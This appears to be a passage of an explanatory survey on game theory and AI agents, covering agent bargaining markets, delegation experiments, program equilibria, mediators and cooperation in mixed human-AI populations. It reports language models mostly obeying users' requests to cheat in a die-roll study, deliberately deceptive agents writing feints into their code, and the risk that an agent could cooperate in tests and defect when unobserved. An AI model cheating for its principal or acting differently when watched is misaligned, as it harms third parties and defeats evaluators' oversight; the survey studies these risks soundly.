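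Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell. The items aggressive sellers sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had asked for about $26 more in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference.

A stated asking price is the closest thing in this market to a declared cost, so the game between users may matter more for the numbers people give their agents than for the tone they ask for. But Anthropic didn't vary the asking prices experimentally, so people who asked for more may have owned better things.

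### Do weaker agents get worse deals?

Anthropic ran the market three more times to compare agents. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, sellers got an average of $2.68 more with Opus than with Haiku, and buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so using the weaker agent cost a user roughly an eighth of the price. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, compared with $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

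The participants barely noticed the difference between the two models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a split that could easily have arisen by chance. They had seen the results of all four runs by then, a comparison that most users of a real agent could never make.

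The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and companies might exploit a weak agent much more aggressively. If people can't tell that they are getting worse deals, they have little reason to switch agents, so the gap could last.

Upgrading all the participants from Haiku to Opus would not help them all equally, because a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. The gains in price would largely cancel out, although the agents might still complete more worthwhile trades. Each user may therefore have a reason to pay for a better agent even when most of her gain comes at the expense of the people she trades with.

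### What people ask their agents to do

A person may also give an assistant instructions she wouldn't carry out herself. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants for each of ten private die rolls according to the number reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine in one of three ways.

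| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing data to train it on | About 50% |
| By setting a goal between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The results were almost the same when people could choose whether to delegate. The 15% figure somewhat overstates dishonesty, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from "maximize accuracy" counted as cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured dishonesty by the reported rolls instead.

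They think vague instructions make cheating feel less bad, since the person never has to say exactly what the machine should do. The loyal friend in the earlier prisoner's dilemma has δ = 0.3 and feels a guilt of 1 about defecting, and she cooperates as long as her guilt is above about 0.43. If giving an agent a vague goal cuts her guilt by more than about 57%, she will let it defect, even though her δ and her true payoffs haven't changed.

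When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, by their own account. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. About half of the human agents refused requests to cheat fully, even though complying earned them more, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly obeyed. The most effective safeguard was a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating, which is hard to write in advance for every task.

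Sourbut and colleagues' measure of alignment includes only the principals' preferences, so it doesn't count harm to anyone outside the game. A machine that reports a six every time for a principal who wants the money therefore counts as perfectly aligned, and a human agent who refuses to do this counts as less aligned.

Delegation can also make people more cooperative. In a collective-risk game, a group must contribute enough to reach a target or risk a loss. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) describes an experiment in which the risk of loss was 90%. When people played for themselves, 66.7% of groups reached the target. The figure was 87% when they chose ready-made agents and 87.5% when they customised their own.

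Han and colleagues suggest that delegation works here as a commitment, because someone who chose an agent before the game can't stop contributing out of anger when others give too little. Making an agent's limits visible to the other players could strengthen the commitment.

Most participants would still have preferred to play for themselves. Han and colleagues think this may be because some members of a group gained much more than others. People may also blame agents unfairly. Of 15 human players in failed groups, 12 believed the humans had contributed more, when the agents had contributed slightly more.

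These results don't contradict those of Köbis and colleagues. In the collective-risk game, most participants said they wanted the group to succeed, and their agents helped them stick to that aim. In the die-roll task, the only thing to gain was extra money from cheating, and the vaguest instructions made it easiest for people to deny that they had asked for it. An agent may therefore make it easier to act on whichever motive the situation encourages, but nobody has tested this by using the same instructions in both games.

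### Whether to check the assistant's work

Users also have to decide how closely to check their assistants' work. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes five strategies. A user can question everything until she could defend it herself, develop the work with the AI, audit its output before using it, check only when the stakes are high, or accept the output by default.

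To study how users affect each other, Hila reduces these to two options, responsible use and delegation with little checking, and assumes that their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The paper gives no numbers, so suppose, for illustration, that two colleagues rely on each other's reports. Checking a report takes its author three hours, and each colleague loses two hours to the errors in an unchecked report.

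An author who skips the check saves three hours and loses two, so she is better off skipping it whatever her colleague does. But if both skip it, each saves three hours and loses four.

Two colleagues face this dilemma only when the errors waste between an hour and a half and three hours of each one's time. Above that range each author will check for her own sake, and below it both are better off without the checks. When a hundred people rely on every report, skipping the checks is bad for the group even if the errors waste only two minutes of each person's time. The more people rely on a report, the harder it is to justify skipping the checks, even with a very accurate assistant. Making principals liable for the errors would give them more reason to check.

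Hila also describes how a group can get stuck. The benefit of delegating is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved and r is the gain from working the same way as others. Quality eventually falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. If r is large enough, delegating can remain attractive anyway, and careful users have to join in because they can't match the output of those who don't check.

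This outcome isn't inevitable in the model. A minority who care about accuracy may keep checking, or organisations may require people to document their sources and checks. Hila has no data on which of these is likely, so the model mainly shows that careless use can spread even if every user chooses sensibly.

More human control doesn't always improve the results, though. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people bargained in groups of three. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser proposed moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate acted by itself. Participants could ignore the AI on any turn.

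Although 44% of participants liked the adviser best and only 19% liked the delegate best, groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. The same model powered the adviser, the coach and the delegate, and its proposals created more joint gains than people's own. But people with the adviser or the coach changed or ignored many of its suggestions and went back to trading much as they would have without it.

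The model was better than humans at this game, so overriding it was more likely to be a mistake than overriding a weaker assistant would be. Total gains can also rise without every player gaining. Some people who rejected a proposal may have been right to think it gave too much to the others.

### A human and an AI as one player

Instead of checking everything or nothing, a person could share control with an AI. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, treat the pair as a single player. At each step, the human and the AI both propose an action, and a rule decides which of them gets to act. The rule depends on how differently they have behaved so far, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

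D = S((P + Q)/2) − ½S(P) − ½S(Q)

P is how often the human has chosen each action in the current situation, and Q is the same for the AI. S is entropy, which is higher when choices are more evenly spread. D is 0 if the two behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. The AI acts if D is below a lower threshold, and the human acts if D is above an upper one. Between the thresholds, the human acts with probability D.

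Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó use thresholds of 0.20 and 0.85 in one of their simulations. With these thresholds, if the human chooses the first of two actions 90% of the time and the AI chooses it 10% of the time, D is about 0.53, so the human acts slightly more often than the AI. If the AI chooses at random instead, D is only about 0.15 and the AI takes over completely, because the rule depends on how similar the choices are and not on how good they are.

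Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó argue that classical game theory can't describe a human and an AI acting as a pair, because the pair's preferences may go in a circle. Suppose the human prefers A to B and B to C, while the AI prefers C to A. If control switches between them, the pair may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, and no single payoff function fits these choices. However, the circle disappears if the model records who was in control for each choice, so ordinary game theory could treat the human and the AI as two players with a rule for whose turn it is.

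In their simulations, the behaviour of the human and the AI became more alike, and in most set-ups they matched after about 15,000 steps. This is largely because, after every step, the model shifts the AI towards whatever action the pair took. It shifts the human towards that action too, but only when D is below the lower threshold, which is when the AI is in control. The final agreement could therefore mean that the AI has learned what the human wants, or that the human has got used to what the AI does. The human was also a program, so the simulations don't show whether a real person would adapt in this way.

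## Cooperation through agents whose limits others can see

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to cooperate has little credibility, because whoever makes it earns more by breaking it. Software may be able to make the promise credible by restricting an agent to certain actions and letting the other player check this restriction before acting. That player then doesn't have to trust the agent's principal.

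### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the others' text before it acts. For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposed a very short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player can therefore gain by being the only one to switch programs, so this is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

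The other program reads mine, so changing my program causes the other one to act differently. Even a causal decision theorist would therefore submit the program that cooperates, so the earlier dispute about copies of a program doesn't arise here.

The same idea can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that it can support any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary. The only condition is that each player gets at least what they could still get if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so two programs could also support an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, which gives them 1.5 and 3.5 respectively. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The players still have to settle on one of these outcomes,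 and one side may have to accept a bad one.

A deal that benefits the players can also hurt everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives an example without software. If every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, no seller gains by undercutting the others, and all of them can charge the monopoly price.

The copy-matching program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which is a problem in practice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a trivial difference, perhaps just a comment in the code, is enough to make two such programs defect against each other. Two people who had the same idea but wrote their programs separately would get 1 each.

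### Proof, simulation and prediction

A more robust program would base its choice on what the other program does rather than on how its code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), programs search for mathematical proofs about each other. The simplest cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two of these programs will cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if a proof of it existed, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can prove the statement, and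 both programs cooperate. They need enough time to find the proof, but their texts don't have to match. No one can exploit them, provided the system proves only true statements.

The action such a program takes when it finds no proof matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit the cautious program, so it defects, while the trusting program cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

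Proofs are poorly suited to today's AI agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. An agent can instead run the other program and see what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. He compares this program to tit-for-tat.

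Suppose the small probability is 10%. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but the chain ends after nine simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players get 3. A player who always defects against one of these programs gets cooperation only 10% of the time and averages 1.3.

This stops working with three players, because each program has to simulate two others and new simulations start faster than old ones end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Their programs can then support almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's can. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, no simulation-based program can support the full range of outcomes.

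A rougher method is to have a language model read the other agent's code and guess what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters in place of formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had them predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

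That would be accurate enough for our prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each cooperate if they judge the other to be a cooperator, and each judgement is independently wrong 12% of the time. They average 2.76, while a defector facing one of them averages 1.36. But people wrote those 239 strategies to play the game, not to fool a reader. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to use deception, their programs included feints. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their own payoff replaced both.

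### Mediators

Players who can't read each other's programs may still be able to trust a third party. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that asks players to let it play on their behalf and then acts as it specified in advance. It can't force anyone to sign up. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both sign up, and defect for a player who signs up alone.

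| | Cooperate | Defect | Sign up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Sign up | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Signing up is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player signs up too. Monderer and Tennenholtz sought behaviour that no group of players could improve on by deviating together, which is a stronger condition than a Nash equilibrium. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied the same question for mediators that choose routes for those who sign up, as a navigation service might.

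*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to get six language models to cooperate in four social dilemmas: mediators, contracts for side payments, repeated play and reputation. Without any of these, the models always defected, unlike Claude Opus 4.6 in Affonso's ten-round games. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play was much less effective when the models faced a variety of partners.

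In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) use "mediator" more broadly, for anyone who shapes the rules so that people choose better agents. In their example, two companies pick agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive or a cheap model, and the second company can also add a tool that shows market prices. In equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second company adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, their payoffs would be 3.91 and 4.23.

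If a platform bans the tool, the companies still choose cheap models, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second company is slightly worse off. It would not have agreed to the ban, so the platform, as mediator, needs the power to impose one.

Another of their mediators needs only enough money to back a promise of payment. Two companies must choose the same format for their agents' messages, and each prefers a different one. The first company gets 5 and the second gets 3 if both use the first's preferred format. These payoffs are reversed if both use the second's, and each company gets −2 if the formats differ. The mediator promises the first company a bonus of 6 if it uses its preferred format and the second company doesn't. That format is then the first company's best choice whatever the second does, so the second adopts it too, and the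 mediator never has to pay. The first company therefore gets 5 and the second gets 3, whereas choosing the format by a coin toss that both could see would give each an average of 4.

Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention can stifle innovation or redistribute gains unfairly, and want ways to work out when it is justified. They also note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no central authority to enforce payments.

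### An AI that can only cooperate

The simplest visible limit is an AI's inability to defect. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, find that when people can choose such an AI, it may eventually destroy the demand for itself.

In the model, a share x of the population are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if their partner is likely enough to do so. The rest are selfish. Everyone plays a single prisoner's dilemma with a random partner, whose type they cannot see. If both sides cooperate, conditional cooperators get a bonus on top of the true payoff. A bonus of 2 raises the value of mutual cooperation to them from 3 to 5.

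Without AI, a conditional cooperator who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q expects 5q from cooperating and 4q + (1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when q is 1/2 or more. Selfish people always defect, so cooperation requires x to be at least 1/2. Below that, everyone, including the conditional cooperators, defects and gets 1.

Now each person picks one of two AIs. The restricted AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. Partners see which AI the other has picked before they act. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI will cooperate with a partner who has a restricted one, because she gets 5 from cooperating and 4 from defecting. When x is below 1/2, she still defects against a partner who also has an unconstrained AI.

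Consider the first conditional cooperator to adopt the restricted AI. If she meets another conditional cooperator, she turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation and gains 4. If she meets a selfish person, he exploits her and she loses 1. Her expected gain is

4x − (1 − x) = 5x − 1,

which is positive when x is above 1/5. Between 1/5 and 1/2, the restricted AI therefore creates cooperation that would not otherwise occur.

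Not every conditional cooperator adopts it. The more of them already have it, the less another one gains, since restricted AIs cooperate with her anyway. Adoption stops when the share of conditional cooperators who use it is

m = 1 − (1 − x)/(4x).

If x is 40%, m is 62.5%. The average true payoffs, without the bonus, are then:

| | Share of population | Average true payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators, restricted AI | 25% | 1.20 |
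| Conditional cooperators, unconstrained AI | 15% | 1.50 |
| Selfish people | 60% | 1.75 |

All three groups do better than the payoff of 1 they would get without AI, but selfish people gain the most. Ao and Wu assume that preferences that earn higher true payoffs slowly become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls toward 1/5, and adoption falls with it. At 1/5, nobody wants the restricted AI any more and everyone defects. A population that starts at or below 1/5 stays where it is.

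Without AI, a population with 40% conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, because everyone would have earned the same. With the restricted AI, the population cooperates for a period but ends up with half as many conditional cooperators.

### Hidden limits, leaky limits and the right to refuse

Ao and Wu also relax three of their assumptions. In the first variant, people see a partner's AI only with probability ρ. An unseen restriction gives a partner no reason to cooperate, so the restricted AI is less attractive. If ρ is above 2/5, the cutoff rises from 1/5 to 1/(5ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the decline stops when a quarter of the population are still conditional cooperators.

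A restriction that sometimes fails has the opposite effect. If it leaves the user free to defect with a small probability ε, partners still expect cooperation, and the user can occasionally protect herself by defecting. With our numbers, the cutoff becomes (1 − ε)/(5 − 2ε) for any ε below 1/4. At ε = 0.1 it is about 19%, so people keep using the AI for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls slightly further.

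The right to refuse a partner could make a bigger difference. If either side refuses, both get a payoff of o, somewhere between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the restricted AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people also adopt it, because otherwise they would have no partners. Everyone gets 3, and neither type has an advantage.

But other equilibria remain in which selfish people do better. If o is 0.5, for example, these equilibria exist whenever conditional cooperators make up more than 20% of the population. They also exist between 10% and about 17%, where nobody would adopt the restricted AI without the right to refuse. Conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium, so refusal can stop their decline but can't reverse it.

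The exploitation happens because the restricted AI cooperates with everyone. Tennenholtz's program and the mediator both defect against players who haven't made the same commitment, so a selfish player gains nothing by staying out. Ao and Wu's users can't choose an AI that cooperates only with others of its kind. If they could, both types adopting it would be an equilibrium, and each would get a payoff of 3. Tewolde and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. With their mechanisms in place, cooperation became more common when the more successful language models spread.

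### Can anyone check the limits?

All of this depends on partners knowing what an agent will do, though they may not need to know everything. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma among eight programs that got only partial information about their opponents. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, everyone defected if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program they faced, but at 48% every simulated population came to cooperate fully. Programs that required certainty needed complete information to cooperate. The exact pattern depends on an assumption about an open question in logic, but high transparency still led to cooperation under the alternative assumption.

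However, the information has to be about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if players can always switch to a program that looks the same to their opponent but acts differently, the only outcomes left are the equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

This is a serious problem for large models, which outsiders mostly know through tests. An agent that can tell tests from real interactions could cooperate in every test and defect when it matters. Oesterheld's simulations have the same problem if the simulated agent can recognise a simulation.

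Current identity standards don't let others verify an agent's limits. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" with details such as its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. Ao and Wu acknowledge that the card doesn't certify any limits on behaviour. Knowing the provider helps a little, since some developers publish rules that users can't override. But the same developers let users adjust much else through instructions that a partner can't see. Those instructions could include a request to cheat, as in the die-roll experiments.

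It may be easier to put the limit outside the model. Ao and Wu mention older commitment devices such as bonds, which the owner forfeits by breaking a promise, and money held in escrow. A short program that controls an agent's payments would be much easier to inspect than the model that negotiates them. This approach works for promises to pay or deliver, but it is hard to see how such a program could enforce a promise to bargain honestly.

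### Do preferences follow material success?

Ao and Wu assume that successful preferences spread. They take this assumption from the indirect evolutionary approach in economics and don't test it. People might copy those who earn more, or teach their children to, but they also learn values from religion, school and friends, and many admire generosity that brings the giver no material gain. Even if material success matters, preferences may take generations to change, while AI products change every few months.

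The model's assumptions also favour selfish people. Partners meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, so a selfish person can always choose the same AI as a conditional cooperator and then defect whenever the AI allows it. Conditional cooperators therefore never do better than selfish people. *What to maximize if you must* reached a more favourable result by assuming that others can at least partly observe a player's preferences. Conditional cooperators would also be harder to exploit if they could recognise each other or mostly dealt with people like themselves.

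The assumption is more plausible for companies. A firm whose agents never exploit a partner may lose business to firms whose agents do, and it can change its policy much faster than people change their values. Firms can also usually choose whom they deal with, so they are better placed than Ao and Wu's randomly matched individuals to refuse partners who won't accept the same limits.

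## Cooperation in populations that contain AI agents

Ao and Wu's model tracks changes in people's preferences. Most models of mixed populations track changes in people's behaviour, which can happen much faster. In these models, a person who sees a neighbour earning more with a different strategy copies it. Evolutionary game theory studies how this kind of copying changes the population over time.

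In the standard model, the population is very large, everyone meets partners at random, and strategies that earn more become more common. If a share ρ of people cooperate, and cooperating earns π_C on average while defecting earns π_D, then ρ changes at a rate proportional to

ρ(1 − ρ)(π_C − π_D).

In the replicator equation with two strategies, each strategy's share of the population stops changing when everyone uses the same strategy or when both earn the same payoff. Every stable resting point is a Nash equilibrium even though nobody in the model works out a best response, so people can reach an equilibrium without understanding the game.

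### Agents that always cooperate

Suppose the population also contains y AI agents for every human, and that these agents always cooperate, whatever they earn. A human then meets an AI with probability y/(1 + y).

In the earlier stag hunt, hunting stag is the better choice when more than three quarters of possible partners hunt stag. AIs that hunt stag count towards that share, so fewer humans need to do so. In chicken, swerving and going straight have the same payoff when two thirds of all drivers swerve. AIs that swerve count towards that share too, but each one gives a human less reason to swerve.

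| AI agents per human | Stag hunt: share of humans who must cooperate for cooperation to spread | Chicken: share of humans who swerve in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

Adding AI agents that cooperate does not make cooperation more attractive to humans in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any partner. Cooperation therefore still dies out among the humans.

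Guo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, prove these results in general, for agents that cooperate with any fixed probability φ. If ρ̂ is the threshold or equilibrium share without AI, the share with AI is

ρ* = ρ̂ + y(ρ̂ − φ).

Unreliable agents harm cooperation in the stag hunt. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if players do it at least 75% of the time on average, and these agents do it half the time. With one such agent per human, the share of humans who must hunt stag rises to 100%, and cooperation collapses if fewer do so at the start.

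In chicken, they find that AI agents that always defect by going straight can make every human cooperate. The humans swerve because too many of the other drivers go straight. With our payoffs, one such AI for every two humans is enough.

Humans gain nothing from this cooperation, though. They average 0 in chicken without any AI, and they still average 0 when that many reckless AIs have made them all swerve. With one reckless AI per human, they average −0.5. When there are instead four AIs per human that always swerve, every human goes straight and averages 0.8. The share of humans who cooperate is therefore a poor measure of how well people are doing, at least in games where one player's restraint lets another take advantage.

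Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, model a market in which some consumers use agents to decide when to run household appliances, and prices vary with demand. Under some conditions, consumers without an agent may benefit disproportionately from the cooperation that other people's agents create.

### When people copy the agents

So far humans have copied only each other. Guo and colleagues also study a version in which a person picks anyone at random, human or AI, and compares earnings. She then copies that player's strategy with probability

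1 / (1 + exp(−K × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

K measures how strongly earnings affect whether she copies another player. When K is 0, she copies half the time regardless of earnings, and when K is large, she almost always copies players who earn more than she does and almost never copies those who earn less.

With a large K, the results are much the same as before. With a small K, cooperative agents increase human cooperation in all three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Guo and colleagues found this numerically, but for agents that always cooperate in our prisoner's dilemma there is a simple formula. The share of humans who cooperate settles at

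y / (e^K − 1),

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. With one AI per human, 58% of humans cooperate when K = 1 but fewer than 1% when K = 5.

People occasionally copy cooperators even though cooperators earn less, and the AIs keep setting an example of cooperation because they never copy anyone. The effect depends entirely on people's willingness to copy behavior that earns them less, and it disappears if they don't treat machines as role models.

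### Agents that cooperate selectively

An AI could also cooperate only with people who cooperate. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) compare these selective agents with unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. They assume that a selective agent can tell in advance what its partner will do.

In our version of the game, a player who meets a selective agent gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating therefore gives 2 more than defecting against a selective agent, but 1 less against a human. Cooperation has the higher average payoff once there is more than one selective agent for every two humans, however many of the humans already cooperate. But humans can't learn to cooperate by copying a selective agent, because it always does what its partner does.

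In a very large population, the share of humans who end up cooperating is:

| How much earnings matter (K) | AI agents per human | Unconditional agents | Selective agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 15% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 58% | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | Under 1% | 100% |

Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in populations of 100 people and on two kinds of network. Unconditional agents did better when earnings mattered little, and selective agents did better when earnings mattered a lot.

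They describe the two cases as slow-moving and fast-moving societies, which is misleading because people with a low K still copy others often but pay little attention to who is earning more. One of their formulas also needs correcting. When K = 1, their general condition implies that unconditional agents must make up 63% of our population before every human cooperates, but their simplified version gives 27%.

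Booker and colleagues also let people use a different K for AI role models than for human ones. If there is one unconditional agent per human, and people use K = 1 for each other but K = 5 for machines, the share who cooperate falls from 58% to about 1%. Whether unconditional agents help therefore depends on how readily people imitate a machine that is visibly earning less than they could, which nobody has measured.

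### Fair offers and strict demands

Selective behaviour also helps in bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers who never swap roles. Proposers offer either half or a tenth of the money. Lenient receivers accept both offers, and strict ones accept only half.

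Song and colleagues find that AI receivers who insist on half increase fairness much more than AI proposers who always offer half. A fair offer is worth the same to a lenient receiver as to a strict one, so generous proposers give nobody a reason to become strict. Strict receivers make low offers less profitable. They find that a single strict AI is enough to make both human groups fair when earnings matter very little, but that it takes about 58 when earnings matter a great deal. In the latter case, generous AI proposers have no effect.

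A selective AI proposer does even better. It predicts what each receiver will accept and offers half only to those who insist on it, so receivers now gain by being strict. In the strongest case reported, about eight of these agents are enough.

The figures of 58 and eight are probably too low. If 58 strict AIs join 100 lenient humans, a low offer still earns a proposer 0.57 on average, compared with 0.50 for a fair one. Fair offers earn more only if more than 80 strict AIs join. By the same kind of calculation, strict receivers earn more than lenient ones only if there are more than 25 selective proposers. Below those numbers, people could become fair only by copying lower earners many times in a row, which would practically never happen when earnings affect copying this strongly. Selective proposers are still needed in the smallest numbers, but they have to know what each receiver will accept,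 which real negotiators have good reason to hide.

### How many agents are best?

Adding more cooperative agents to a social network, where people deal only with their neighbours, does not always increase cooperation. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, place bots at random in a network where everyone has four neighbours. Humans play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and copy the human neighbours who do well. Cooperation is highest when bots occupy between 40% and 50% of the places.

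They compare two kinds of bot. One rewards cooperators and gives defectors nothing, much like Booker's selective agents. The other is neutral and gives everyone nothing. In their main simulations, cooperating gives the other player 3.5 times what it costs. Their formula then implies:

| | Bots needed before most humans cooperate | Highest share of humans who cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | – | 42% |
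| Neutral bots | 17% of places | About 56% |
| Bots that reward cooperators | 5% of places | About 78% |

In a network, cooperators survive by clustering together so that they mostly benefit each other, which is easier when each person has few human neighbours. On networks like this one, cooperation generally spreads only if the ratio of benefit to cost is greater than the number of neighbours, so it narrowly fails with four neighbours and a ratio of 3.5. Neutral bots help by taking up some of the places around each person, which reduces the number of defectors who can exploit her.

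Too many bots separate cooperators from each other and cut defectors off from the cooperators they might have copied. If nearly every neighbour is a bot, hardly anyone has a human to copy, and behaviour drifts back towards an even split between cooperation and defection.

In a population where everyone meets everyone, neutral bots would change nothing, because they would add the same amount to the earnings of cooperators and defectors and there would be no clusters to protect. The optimum of 40% to 50% comes from the network and the assumption that earnings barely influence whom people copy, so it isn't a target for real platforms.

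The agents' positions in a network also affect cooperation. Guo and colleagues put ten agents into a network in which a few members have far more connections than the rest. The agents had little effect when placed at random, but they raised cooperation markedly in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt when placed at the ten best-connected positions. The people who decide which accounts get the most attention on a platform may therefore influence cooperation more than those who decide how many bots there are.

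### The machine penalty

All these models represent humans as equations or simulated players. Real people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a tendency that researchers call the machine penalty. For example, drivers are less willing to give way to a self-driving car than to a human driver.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested whether language models could overcome the penalty. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Before choosing, the two players sent each other two messages each. Some students played other students, and the rest played agents based on GPT-4 with one of three personalities:

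- **Cooperative** agents tried to help their partner, and almost always cooperated.
- **Selfish** agents cared only about their own points, and mostly defected.
- **Fair** agents balanced their own interest against the joint interest, with slightly more weight on their own. They usually cooperated.

In the main results, students knew whether they were playing a human or a machine. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students. They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents, and also significantly less with cooperative ones, by about half a standard deviation. The results were similar when Wang and colleagues didn't disclose what the partner was.

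All three kinds of agent were good at getting people to promise to cooperate. People often broke those promises, and more often with machines than with humans. The cooperative agents kept their own promises, while the fair agents occasionally broke theirs, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents succeed because they behave more like people, who are willing to cooperate but not unconditionally. Students who played with fair agents also expected the most cooperation from other students in the same situation, and this expectation was the best predictor of whether a student cooperated. When the agents were cooperative, some students expected their peers to return the agents' cooperation, while others expected them to exploit it.

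This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Wang and colleagues found that humans cooperated most when agents broke a few promises, and less when they broke none or many. But the three agent personalities, which broke promises at very different rates, also differed in how they argued and what they said, so this pattern may mostly reflect those differences. The result is therefore not good evidence that companies should program their agents to break an occasional promise.

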